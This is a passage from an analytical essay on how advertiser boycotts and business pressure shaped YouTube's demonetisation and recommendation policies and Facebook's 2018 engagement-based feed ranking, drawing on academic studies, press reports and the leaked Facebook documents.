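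### Changing what the recommender promotes

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and blatantly false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. The videos would stay on the site, and people could still find them through search or in recommendations from channels they subscribed to. Human evaluators judged videos against public guidelines, and engineers used their judgements to train the recommender. YouTube expected the policy to apply to less than 1% of its content and began with a very small set of videos in the United States. As with the tabloid videos in 2015, YouTube kept its general objective and made an exception for some kinds of content.

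The announcement cites viewers' experience and YouTube's responsibility to its users, and does not mention advertisers. This is weak evidence of YouTube's motives, since a company would rather be seen to act for its users than for its advertisers. The timing is better evidence. Most advertisers had been back for over a year by then, and AT&T returned that same month because of controls over ad placement. The examples in the announcement also differ from the videos that had driven companies away. Fear of another boycott may have influenced the decision, which would make it at least partly self-correction. But outsiders and YouTube's own staff were also criticizing what it promoted, and there is no way to tell how much each pressure contributed.

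Advertisers had a clearer influence on "quality watch time", a metric partly meant to suit them. Bergen and Shaw wrote in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced it within the past two years, so it came after the first boycott. YouTube's managers used such metrics to decide staff pay and design the recommender, so a new metric could change the recommender's objective. But YouTube was also responding to criticism that its service was addictive, and it had turned to viewers' satisfaction in 2016, before any of the boycotts. Alongside quality watch time, it introduced a second metric that counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments, which suggests that it was not abandoning time as its goal.

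The February 2019 boycott is the best test of whether advertisers could force a change in recommendations, because recommendations were part of the complaint. Euronews (2019) reported that Watson's film showed YouTube recommending videos of underage girls to people who had been watching videos of adult women. Epic Games, through its advertising agency, asked how YouTube would eliminate such content from the service, which went further than asking YouTube to run Epic's ads elsewhere.

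YouTube deleted accounts and channels, reported illegal activity to the authorities and disabled comments on tens of millions of videos. It also planned to bar comments on videos of older children that seemed likely to attract predators, according to KQED. These measures dealt with the comments that had alarmed advertisers but did not change how the recommender led viewers from one video of a child to the next.

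### How the cost reached creators

Four months after the first boycott began, eight creators told Digiday that demonetisation was still hurting them. Phil DeFranco, who had about 5.6 million subscribers, lost 30% of his advertising revenue within the first month. H3h3Productions, which had about 4.7 million, said it was making only 15% of its usual monthly income from YouTube. Bergen and Shaw found that some channels lost millions of dollars. These are prominent creators with a grievance, so their losses are probably not typical. Still, the losses are proportionally far larger than the 7.5% that Nomura gave as its worst case for YouTube.

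This is partly because advertisers' money can move to other videos, while creators depend on income from their own. Suppose an advertiser spends $100,000 a month on YouTube, of which $5,000 goes to videos that YouTube then demonetises. If the advertiser keeps its budget the same, the $5,000 goes to other videos. YouTube earns as much as before, other creators earn slightly more, and the creators of the demonetised videos lose their share of the $5,000. YouTube loses revenue only if the remaining videos cannot absorb the money or the advertiser cuts its budget.

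Demonetisation also led creators to make fewer videos. In *Content demonetisation and creators' participation*, Rasskazova (2026) studied the first boycott using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. She estimates that affected creators published about 10% fewer videos a week. The fall ranged from 1% to 12% depending on audience size, and from 8% to 12% depending on the main type of video.

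In the same study, 3.3% of creators became inactive between March and October 2017. This is a less reliable sign of harm than the fall in output, because some creators quit in any seven-month period, and attributing the departures to demonetisation would require knowing how many would have left anyway.

### Creators just below 1,000 subscribers

The 2018 threshold allows a more precise comparison. Creators who lost access to the Partner Program had fewer subscribers than those who kept it, and might have uploaded fewer videos anyway. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues therefore use regression discontinuity, which compares channels just above and below the cut-off. A channel with 980 subscribers probably differed very little from one with 1,020, but the rule removed only the smaller one for having too few subscribers. If uploads are sharply lower just below 1,000 subscribers than just above, the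 rule is the most likely cause.

In simplified form, the researchers fit this equation to the channels near the cut-off:

uploads = a + (b × subscribers) + (c × watch time) + (d × lost access)

"Lost access" is 1 for a channel below the cut-off and 0 for one above it. The equation allows the relation between subscribers and uploads to differ on the two sides, and channels closer to the cut-off get more weight. The number *d* is the size of the jump at 1,000 subscribers, which is the estimated effect of losing access.

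The main sample is 484 German creators with 900 to 1,200 subscribers. It excludes channels with 990 to 1,010, in case their owners had pushed their counts over the threshold. In the six months after the rule took effect, creators who had lost access uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who had kept it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the six months before the rule, which supports the view that the rule caused the difference.

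By a rough calculation, losing access halved a creator's output. The fall of 2.8 videos a month is close to the sample average of 3.2, but that average includes the lower output of the roughly 80% of creators who had lost access. If the gap was 2.8 throughout the sample, creators who lost access made about 2.7 videos a month and those who kept it made about 5.5.

The videos may also have become worse and less varied. The share of likes among all likes and dislikes was 4.8 percentage points lower for creators who had lost access, though this estimate is only weakly significant. These creators also used 25 fewer distinct keywords a month to describe their videos (the sample average was 42), partly because they made fewer videos.

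Most of these creators had been earning less than $100 a year, so the strength of their reaction is surprising. The researchers found a fall in uploads among more experienced creators but no significant fall among newer ones, and they suggest that people who had invested years in YouTube felt the loss of partner status as a rejection. If so, YouTube's figures on lost earnings greatly understate how much the rule hurt these creators. The study may also understate the harm, because about 46% of the creators in the original data had left YouTube by late 2020 and the main analysis covers only those who stayed. It also provides no evidence about creators with much larger audiences, for whom the threshold made no difference.

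This loss of output posed little risk to YouTube. In 2017 people were uploading 400 hours of video to the site every minute, and channels with around 1,000 subscribers accounted for little of what viewers watched. In November 2020 YouTube changed its policy so that it could run ads on videos without paying their creators. Small channels could now carry ads, but they still had to meet the threshold to receive a share of the money.

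### Moving to Patreon

Some creators replaced part of the lost income by asking their audience to pay. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube "Adpocalypse"*, followed more than 11,000 video creators on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a monthly subscription, from August 2017 to August 2018. They compared the roughly 85% who linked to a YouTube channel with the rest, before and after Wojcicki announced stricter checks in December 2017.

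Relative to creators who were not on YouTube, those who were gained about 13% more paying subscribers and earned about 14% more on Patreon. They also posted about 7% more subscriber-only material, while the amount they posted for free did not change significantly. The extra income was small for most of them, since the median creator in the sample earned $54 a month on Patreon and 14% of that is less than $8. The study has no data on what these creators lost on YouTube, so it cannot show how much of the loss they recovered. It also begins five months after the first wave of demonetisation, when some creators may already have moved.

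Andres and colleagues conclude that toxic content migrated to Patreon as well. They used software to score the titles of YouTube creators' Patreon posts and found that total toxicity rose by about 9%. This was because there were more posts; the average post was no more toxic than before. The researchers did not measure toxicity on YouTube, so they cannot tell whether it fell there. The result is more consistent with creators moving to Patreon than with them moving their most toxic material there.

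Rasskazova's *Advertiser-friendly production?* (2025) uses a much larger dataset of 34.9 million videos that 81,963 channels uploaded between January 2016 and September 2019. It looks for changes in the number, length and keywords of videos over this period, which covers all three boycotts. The published abstract describes this design but gives no estimates. Such data can show whether creators adapted to advertisers' tastes, but not which of their videos YouTube then recommended.

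### Whether demonetised videos get fewer recommendations

Many creators suspect that a video without ads also gets fewer recommendations. YouTube had a possible motive before November 2020, because it earned no advertising revenue from a demonetised video and might have earned some if the viewer had watched another. If the creators are right, advertisers indirectly influenced the recommender, even where YouTube meant only to change where ads appeared.

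Dunna, Keith and colleagues come closest to testing this in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*. Between July and September 2020, they repeatedly checked 354,884 videos from 9,695 channels for signs of advertising. Only about 0.5% lost their ads after publication. Another 11% never carried any, and the researchers could not tell whether YouTube or the creator was responsible.

Large channels fared better when YouTube removed their ads. Channels with more than a million subscribers got their ads back in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for channels with fewer than 100,000. The smaller channels also waited about twice as long, with a median of 228 hours against 113. This agrees with Caplan and Gillespie's account in *Tiered Governance and Demonetization*, in which YouTube gives different creators different rules and different protection when it removes their ads.

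Dunna and colleagues compared the views a channel gained in the week before it lost ads on a video with the views it gained in the week after. These weekly gains fell by 9.9% on average, while those of channels that kept their ads rose by 1.9%. The difference of 11.8 percentage points is statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 point to more than 21.

The result also varies by channel size. Channels with between 100,000 and a million subscribers show a fall of about 30 points. Smaller and larger channels show increases, neither statistically significant, so the evidence does not support the paper's broader claim that demonetisation harms the growth of smaller channels. The estimate is based on 226 demonetised videos from 109 channels. For the 88 of those videos that had captions, the channels' weekly gain in views rose by 24%, so the average depends heavily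 on which videos are in the sample.

Dunna and colleagues think their result supports the creators' suspicion. But a channel can lose views because YouTube recommends it less, because its creator posts less after losing money, or because its latest videos happen to interest fewer people. The researchers had view counts but not recommendation counts. To separate these explanations, they would need YouTube's records of how often it showed people each video before and after removing the ads.

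## Facebook ranks by comments and reactions, 2018

In January 2018, between YouTube's second and third boycotts, Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed and began ranking posts by meaningful social interactions (MSI). The change had a commercial reason and achieved most of what managers wanted. But within a year, Facebook's own researchers were writing that MSI rewarded outrage.

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from documents that Frances Haugen took when she left Facebook in 2021. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 of them, including research reports, presentations and employees' posts on an internal message board. They are good evidence of what employees measured and argued about, but weaker evidence of what the company decided. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* makes this point, calling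 the press coverage, including Platformer's own, naive about the role such posts play inside Facebook.

### Falling interaction in 2017

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that comments, likes and reshares all declined through 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Teams looked for the cause, but one data scientist said in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams' best guess was that video and other professional material had crowded out posts by friends.

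Another employee suggested in a May 2018 presentation that ranking itself was partly responsible. According to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin), the employee argued that adding friends has almost no downside in a ranked feed, because the feed hides posts from people who don't interest you, and that users therefore end up with many acquaintances and share fewer personal posts. But the employee noted that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off, so the company was unlikely to try that remedy.

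None of this had yet shown up in Facebook's financial results. Facebook (2018) reported revenue of $40.7 billion for 2017, up 47% on the year before, and 1.40 billion daily users in December, up 14%. The one bad sign was that daily users in the United States and Canada fell in the last quarter of 2017, for the first time in the company's history, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. The News Feed team had chosen its new goal in November, before that quarter ended.

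In an internal training video, an employee gave two reasons for the change. One was an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video. The other was that "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them", which is the argument for market correction. Zuckerberg publicly described the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being, but if the second reason was the real one, Facebook was correcting itself to protect its business. Mother Jones (2020) had already reported that executives worried more about falling engagement than about criticism of political disinformation.

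### The announcement and the share price

Zuckerberg announced on 11 January 2018 that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands, as Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018) reported. He expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall, but said the business would benefit in the long term. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said Facebook was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform", according to Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

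The shares closed 4.5% lower the next day, according to The Georgia Straight's *Facebook share price falls after Mark Zuckerberg overhauls news feed*. Randewich and Venugopal, writing for Reuters, put the loss of market value at about $23 billion and attributed it to fears that people would spend less time on Facebook. So in this case, investors first penalized Facebook for promising to reduce usage.

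On 31 January Facebook said it had cut the time people spent on the service by roughly 50 million hours a day. The cut came from changes made in the last quarter of 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, and not from MSI, which had just launched. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) gives the fall as about 5%, which implies a total of about a billion hours a day. The average daily user's time on Facebook fell by about two minutes, from around 43.

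Facebook's advertising revenue still rose by 48% in that quarter, to $12.8 billion. Executives said that average revenue per ad was up a lot, so higher ad prices more than made up for the lost minutes. A company growing this fast can lose 5% of its usage and still increase its revenue, so its managers could overlook a loss of that size if they had not caused it deliberately.

### How the points worked

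Employees built the first version of MSI in just over a month. To choose the weights, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was responding than about the form of the response, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. The team also studied experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many more posts people wrote as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected how much people valued each kind of feedback and partly how well it addressed the company's problem of getting people to keep posting.

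According to Metz, in the first half of 2018 Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text, and 15 for a reply to an event invitation. It gave 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, meaning one with at least five tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz give the same points for everything except invitations.

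Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people. The number was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Employees used the total as a target for the ranker and to judge proposed changes to the product.

With these points, the ranker's score for a post was, in simplified form:

score = m × [1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 5 × P(plain reshare) + 30 × P(significant comment) + …] + downstream MSI

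Here *m* is the relationship multiplier. The last term, downstream MSI, is the interaction the ranker predicts the post will get later from people further down a chain of reshares. The real formula was far more complicated. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook's software could take more than 10,000 signals into account.

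Suppose one friend posts a photo of her garden and another demands that the council ban dogs from the beach. The example below uses the documented point values and invented probabilities.

| Act | Points | Garden: chance | Garden: score | Dogs: chance | Dogs: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.10 |
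| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 0.86 | | 1.93 |

If nobody responds in more than one way, over a third of the people who see the garden post respond to it, compared with about one in six for the dog post. The dog post still scores more than twice as high, almost entirely because of comments. The five-token rule adds to its advantage, because a comment like "So pretty!" is too short to earn the full 30 points that "You have clearly never owned a dog" receives.

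The multiplier partly protected against this. If the author of the post about dogs is only a member of the same group, the post's score falls to 0.97, still just above the garden post's. If the author is a stranger, it falls to 0.58, and the garden post ranks higher.

The downstream term can undo that protection. Suppose each reshare reaches 100 more people, who are strangers to the author and comment at the same rate as before, and the ranker applies the stranger multiplier of 0.3 to their comments. The post about dogs gains 0.02 × 100 × 0.05 × 30 × 0.3, or 0.90 points. The post about the garden gains only 0.02 because hardly anyone reshares it. The stranger's post about dogs now outscores the friend's post about the garden by 1.48 to 0.88.

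### What the change did for usage

Facebook's tests in August 2018 found that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and had mostly increased the number of people using the service each day. Researchers who reviewed the change in November 2019 called it "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue and time spent in the feed. But Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both may be right, since people can spend more time in the feed and less on the rest of Facebook.

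Outside data also suggest that interaction recovered. In early 2019, likes, comments, shares and reactions were 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017, according to figures from the tracking company NewsWhip in Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019). NewsWhip thought the focus on friends and family might have contributed. "Angry" was the most common reaction to political content, though Nieman Lab notes that such material might have risen even without the ranking.

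The exceptions show how quickly Facebook could act when an objective reduced its number of users. In April 2018, three months after the launch, researchers found that MSI was reducing daily use of Facebook on Android phones in India, measured by number of users. They concluded that Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it would use this mix.

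India is a clear case of self-correction, with no boycott or regulator involved. But the remedy was more video, which Zuckerberg had described in January as worse for people's well-being than contact with friends. Facebook made the change to stop losing users, whether or not it was good for them. In early 2019 the ranking team went further, concluding that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" (visits to the service) and that ranking public content would work better.

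### Angrier posts

The first signs of trouble came in the summer of 2018, when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. People did find posts from close friends more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the effects of the weight given to comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

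That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for writing it. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

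Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018 (Breitbart's had fallen by 46%). Facebook's researchers checked his complaint. In November 2018 one of them found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed to other popular publishers. This is only a correlation, and a story about race might attract both clicks and abuse under any ranking. The researcher nevertheless drew a commercial conclusion, writing that Facebook could "keep feeding users fast-food, but that only works for so long".

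Political parties described the same incentive. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team said its posts had gone from 50% negative before the change to 80% negative after it. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties that had become more negative had a motive to blame the algorithm, and the Polish figures are one team's own estimate. But parties in very different countries gave similar accounts, which are consistent with the weights.

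The American evidence is more ambiguous. Republican leaders complained to Facebook in June 2018, and Donald Trump's former digital strategist thought the change was meant to suppress conservative videos. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a later study that found nearly the opposite. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with local Republican parties' pages had risen on Facebook but not on Twitter. The researchers thought the change might have doubled the shares of local Republican posts relative to Democratic ones. The comparison with Twitter makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, but the researchers could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

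Facebook's internal researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." Data scientists there concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material was making angry voices louder, and one of them called the effect on politics and news "an increasing liability".

Facebook replied publicly that polarisation is much older than its 2018 ranking change. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it does not contradict the narrower claim by the company's researchers that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more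 negative.

An experiment on Facebook users during the 2020 US election gives each side some support. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, it found that reshares amplify political news but don't detectably affect beliefs or opinions. But such an experiment can't measure the effect that the parties described, because a party writes the same posts for the people in the experiment as for everyone else.

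### Zuckerberg's condition

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Preliminary tests later showed that weakening the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

The change depended on software that could recognise civic and health posts, and the software often failed in the countries where the danger was greatest. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* therefore proposed testing three measures that would work whatever a post was about. The test would run for one month in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk of violence, with 3% of users in three test groups and 1% in a control group. The measures were to slow down posts spreading quickly through reshares, to demote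 posts two or more reshares away from their source, and to drop the downstream term for all content. Facebook had already used the second measure in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee reported that it reduced inflammatory content there.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented Zuckerberg with the idea of a wider change. According to her April 2020 memo on the meeting, he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. The memo is a manager's account of a meeting with the chief executive, so it is much closer to a company decision than most of the leaked posts.

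Under this condition, Facebook judged fixes for MSI's faults by their effect on MSI. A fix that works by discouraging arguments also reduces comments, so it counts as a loss under MSI even if everyone is happier. Protecting MSI would still make commercial sense if raising it reliably increased visits, but Facebook's ranking team had concluded a year earlier that it no longer had much effect on them. Facebook seems to have kept protecting MSI after the original business case for it had weakened.

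Facebook also tried keeping the objective but cutting the scores of posts that its software judged harmful, usually by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. According to Merrill and Oremus, the average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, and halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed. Facebook also gave live video up to 600 times the usual weight to encourage people to broadcast, and employees found that this had helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook cut the maximum to 60 times only after rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

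### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five alternatives to the like button in 2016, including "love", "haha" and "angry". Late in 2017, when Facebook planned to count each one as five likes, an employee asked whether this would favour controversial posts. In a message that Canal Meio reproduces, the employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, whereas "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry faces and therefore more distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible.

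Facebook gave all the emoji the same weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Washington Post for giving the false impression that Facebook singled out anger for promotion. Facebook's mistake was to treat every strong response as a sign that people wanted more of the same. Zuckerberg once told a user who asked for a dislike button to use the angry face, which would have brought that user more of what they disliked.

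In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each emoji reaction from five likes to four. By 2019 researchers had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, and that July employees began circulating proposals to cut the weight of some emoji further. Managers backed out at the last minute because they were wary of valuing some emotions above others. In 2020 Facebook reduced all the emoji to 1.5 likes, then set "angry" to zero in September after new research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Reputation also played a part, since employees asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public. The change came within months of the 2020 advertiser boycott, but employees had already proposed cuts in 2019.

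Afterwards people saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and according to one of the leaked documents their activity on Facebook did not fall. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. Activity may have held steady because "angry" contributed so little to posts' scores overall. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. With each emoji worth 1.5 likes, "angry" supplied less than 1% of the points from those three buttons. Its share was presumably much higher on divisive posts, which would explain how such a small change could improve the feed.

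This suggests that the repair cost little, but it doesn't support the claim that markets force companies to make repairs. Facebook made the change nearly three years after the first warning, and nothing in the documents suggests that the delay cost it money.

### Less politics, then more

Facebook went further in February 2021, a month after the attack on the Capitol, when Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that the company would temporarily show less political content to a small share of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. They said that users did not want politics to take over their feeds. That August, Facebook began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts and more to predicted complaints. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the drawbacks of engagement-based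 measures outweighed the benefits on sensitive subjects such as politics.

Late in 2021 Zuckerberg and the board chose a more drastic version, in which Facebook would completely ignore predicted comments and shares for civic posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Techdirt quotes in *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg and the board were tired of accusations of bias and censorship, and that advertisers and investors had pressed the company for years to clean up its role in politics. Commercial pressure was therefore one of several plausible reasons for the decision.

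According to 何's Chinese-language summary of the same report, *【社群平台治理挑戰】華爾街日報揭露 臉書一度採取激進手段「靜音」政治和健康類內容*, views of civic content fell by nearly a third and comments on it by two-thirds. Angry reactions fell by 25% across the platform, and bullying, misinformation and graphic violence also declined. Users said their feeds were more worth their time, but they logged in 0.18% less often.

A fall of 0.18% is about the size of the individual gains that YouTube's engineers were working for in 2016. If revenue fell by the same proportion, Facebook's parent company would lose about $155 million a year, based on its 2020 revenue of $86 billion. A company that optimises hard for usage would take that loss seriously, even though users rated the new feed more highly.

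The measure also removed things people wanted, so it does not follow that they came to Facebook for the anger. According to an internal presentation, most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting. They disliked divisiveness and misinformation. Established news outlets such as CNN and Fox News lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and the share of Americans who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%.

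An internal analysis concluded that the approach achieved some of its aims at a "high and inefficient cost", and Zuckerberg ended it by late June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*. In July Facebook adopted a milder version worldwide, which reduced the weight of comments and shares for political posts instead of ignoring them. By November political content made up less than 3% of what American users saw, down from about 6% around the 2020 election.

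The milder version did not last either. *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, a study of Italian politicians' visibility on Facebook, records that Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, reversed course in January 2025, two and a half years after the worldwide launch. Even if advertisers had helped bring about the reduction, it would not count as a self-correction, because a self-correction has to last.

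### Growth until 2021

Facebook's overall results show no sign that MSI drove away users or advertisers. Monthly users rose from 2.13 billion at the end of 2017 to nearly 3 billion by September 2021, and annual revenue more than doubled, from $40.7 billion in 2017 to $86 billion in 2020. These totals are weak evidence, because the revenue includes Instagram's and Facebook might have grown even faster with a better objective. The internal tests are more informative because they compared MSI with an alternative, and for 2018 they mostly favoured MSI. The leaked accounts of MSI don't mention advertisers leaving because of the ranking, although many boycotted Facebook in 2020 over hateful content.

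The number of active users fell for the first time in figures published in February 2022, and the company lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value. This was four years after MSI began and more than a year after the weight of the "angry" reaction had dropped to zero, so a delayed reaction to angry posts is a poor explanation for the decline. Managers were worried about TikTok. Every's *Facebook's Capitulation* describes a 2022 internal memo, "Building the Discovery Engine", in which Tom Alison, the head of the Facebook app, planned to compete with TikTok by recommending posts from people users weren't connected to.

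So recommended content displaced the friends-and-family feed that MSI was meant to restore. Meta still says it ranks posts from friends, groups and pages by using people's likes, comments and shares, among thousands of other signals, to predict what will interest them.

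## The advertiser boycott of Facebook, 2020

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies publicly stopped advertising on Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram to protest against hate speech and misinformation. Clegg later cited the boycott as evidence that Facebook has a financial interest in reducing hateful content. The boycott had organisers and a published list of demands, unlike the YouTube boycotts, which began with newspaper reports and a blogger's film. The list makes it easier to compare what the organisers wanted with what they got.

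### The ten demands

The campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, began on 17 June 2020, about three weeks after police in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd. Its organisers included the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change, all American civil rights organisations. They were angry that Facebook treated inflammatory posts by President Trump more leniently than other platforms did.

Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* lists ten demands. The coalition wanted Facebook to have a senior executive with civil rights expertise, submit to regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, and refund companies whose ads had appeared beside content that Facebook later removed. It also wanted Facebook to take down groups devoted to white supremacy, militias or violent conspiracies, stop exempting politicians from its rules, and let victims of severe harassment speak to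 an employee.

Nearly all of the demands concern moderation, which covers what posts and groups Facebook allows and how it enforces its rules. Only the sixth deals directly with recommendation. In it, the organisers asked Facebook to stop recommending or amplifying groups associated with hate, misinformation or conspiracies, as well as content from those groups. Like YouTube's 2019 policy on borderline videos, this would have made an exception for some material and left the engagement objective unchanged. None of the demands mentions the weights on comments and reshares. The organisers could hardly have asked for different weights, because the internal research linking those weights to toxic posts did not become public until 2021.

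### How much advertising stopped

The most widely quoted figures are estimates of advertising spending by the company Pathmatics. According to The New York Times' *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*, the 100 largest advertisers spent $221.4 million on Facebook from 1 to 29 July, 12% less than the $251.4 million that the top 100 had spent a year earlier. Nine of the 100 had formally announced a pullback, and they cut their spending from $26.2 million to about $0.5 million.

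The shortfall is therefore $30 million. Facebook reported third-quarter revenue of $21.5 billion, or about $7.2 billion a month, up 22% from the year before. On these figures, the largest advertisers withheld about 0.4% of a month's revenue.

This figure is probably too low. Pathmatics may have counted only American ads, since *These big companies have cut the most daily ad dollars* (Abril, 2020) describes its data that way. Facebook also told investors that its top 100 advertisers supplied 16% of its advertising revenue in the second quarter. That is nearly $1 billion a month, more than four times what Pathmatics recorded for July. A 12% cut in that sum would be about $117 million.

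The comparison with 2019 also misses cuts by companies that had recently increased their budgets. Disney spent around $210 million on Facebook in six months to promote its new streaming service, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Spend On Facebook Down More Than 31% In Late June*, and then reduced its spending without joining the campaign. Its spending had averaged about $35 million a month, more than the whole $30 million shortfall, and little of it would appear in figures for July 2019.

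Colin Sebastian, an analyst at the brokerage Baird, compared July with the previous quarter instead. According to Abril, he found that the top 500 advertisers had cut $80 million in spending by 17 July, and he forecast that Facebook would lose $200 million over the month. The public list of boycotters did not reliably show which companies had cut their spending. Samsung never joined but reduced its spending by about $160,000 a day, while some Unilever brands kept buying ads after the company had joined.

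Most of the money soon came back. *Despite media attention* (Williamson, 2020) cites figures from the advertising agency Tinuiti. About a quarter of the agency's Facebook clients paused their ads for all of July, and roughly three-quarters of those clients returned in August.

Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego held out and were in their fifth month of boycott in November 2020 (Abril, 2020, *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago*). Lego had moved some of its advertising to Instagram, which Facebook owns, so Facebook still received part of Lego's budget. Microsoft, Facebook's third-largest advertiser in 2019, had cut its spending from an average of $5.1 million a month to almost nothing. The $5.1 million was less than 0.1% of Facebook's monthly revenue.

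### How an auction replaces lost advertisers

Facebook sells advertising space by auction, so when a company leaves, the space goes to another bidder. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which simplifies the real auction. To use invented numbers, a soft drinks company bids $12 for 1,000 showings of an ad, a shoe shop bids $11 and a skincare firm bids $10.50. The soft drinks company wins and pays $11. If it joins a boycott, the shoe shop wins and pays $10.50, so Facebook loses only 50 cents of the $11 it would have received.

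Facebook can also lose money when a losing bidder leaves. If the shoe shop drops out instead, the soft drinks company still wins but pays $10.50, so Facebook again loses 50 cents. Estimates of how much spending boycotters withdrew therefore don't measure Facebook's loss. They leave out the payments from bidders who take the boycotters' places, which reduce the loss, and the lower prices paid by remaining advertisers, which increase it.

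A boycott does more damage when most of the high bidders for the same audience leave together. If all three companies in the example left and the next two bids were $6 and $5, Facebook would receive $5 instead of $11. Such a drop is less likely in the real auction, which doesn't compare bids on price alone. Facebook charges less for ads it judges more relevant to their audience, as The Markup explains, so a small firm with a well-aimed ad can win against a richer brand.

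Facebook had more than 9 million active advertisers in July 2020 and more than 10 million by its third-quarter results, most of them small or medium-sized, according to AdExchanger. Many could not afford to join the boycott. ProMarket (2020) argued that most advertisers had come to depend on Facebook's tools for targeting ads at likely customers. Bryan Karas, who runs a marketing agency, told Abril that a young company whose "lifeblood is new customers" had to keep advertising and risk bad publicity, whereas Coca-Cola could stop advertising and be praised for it.

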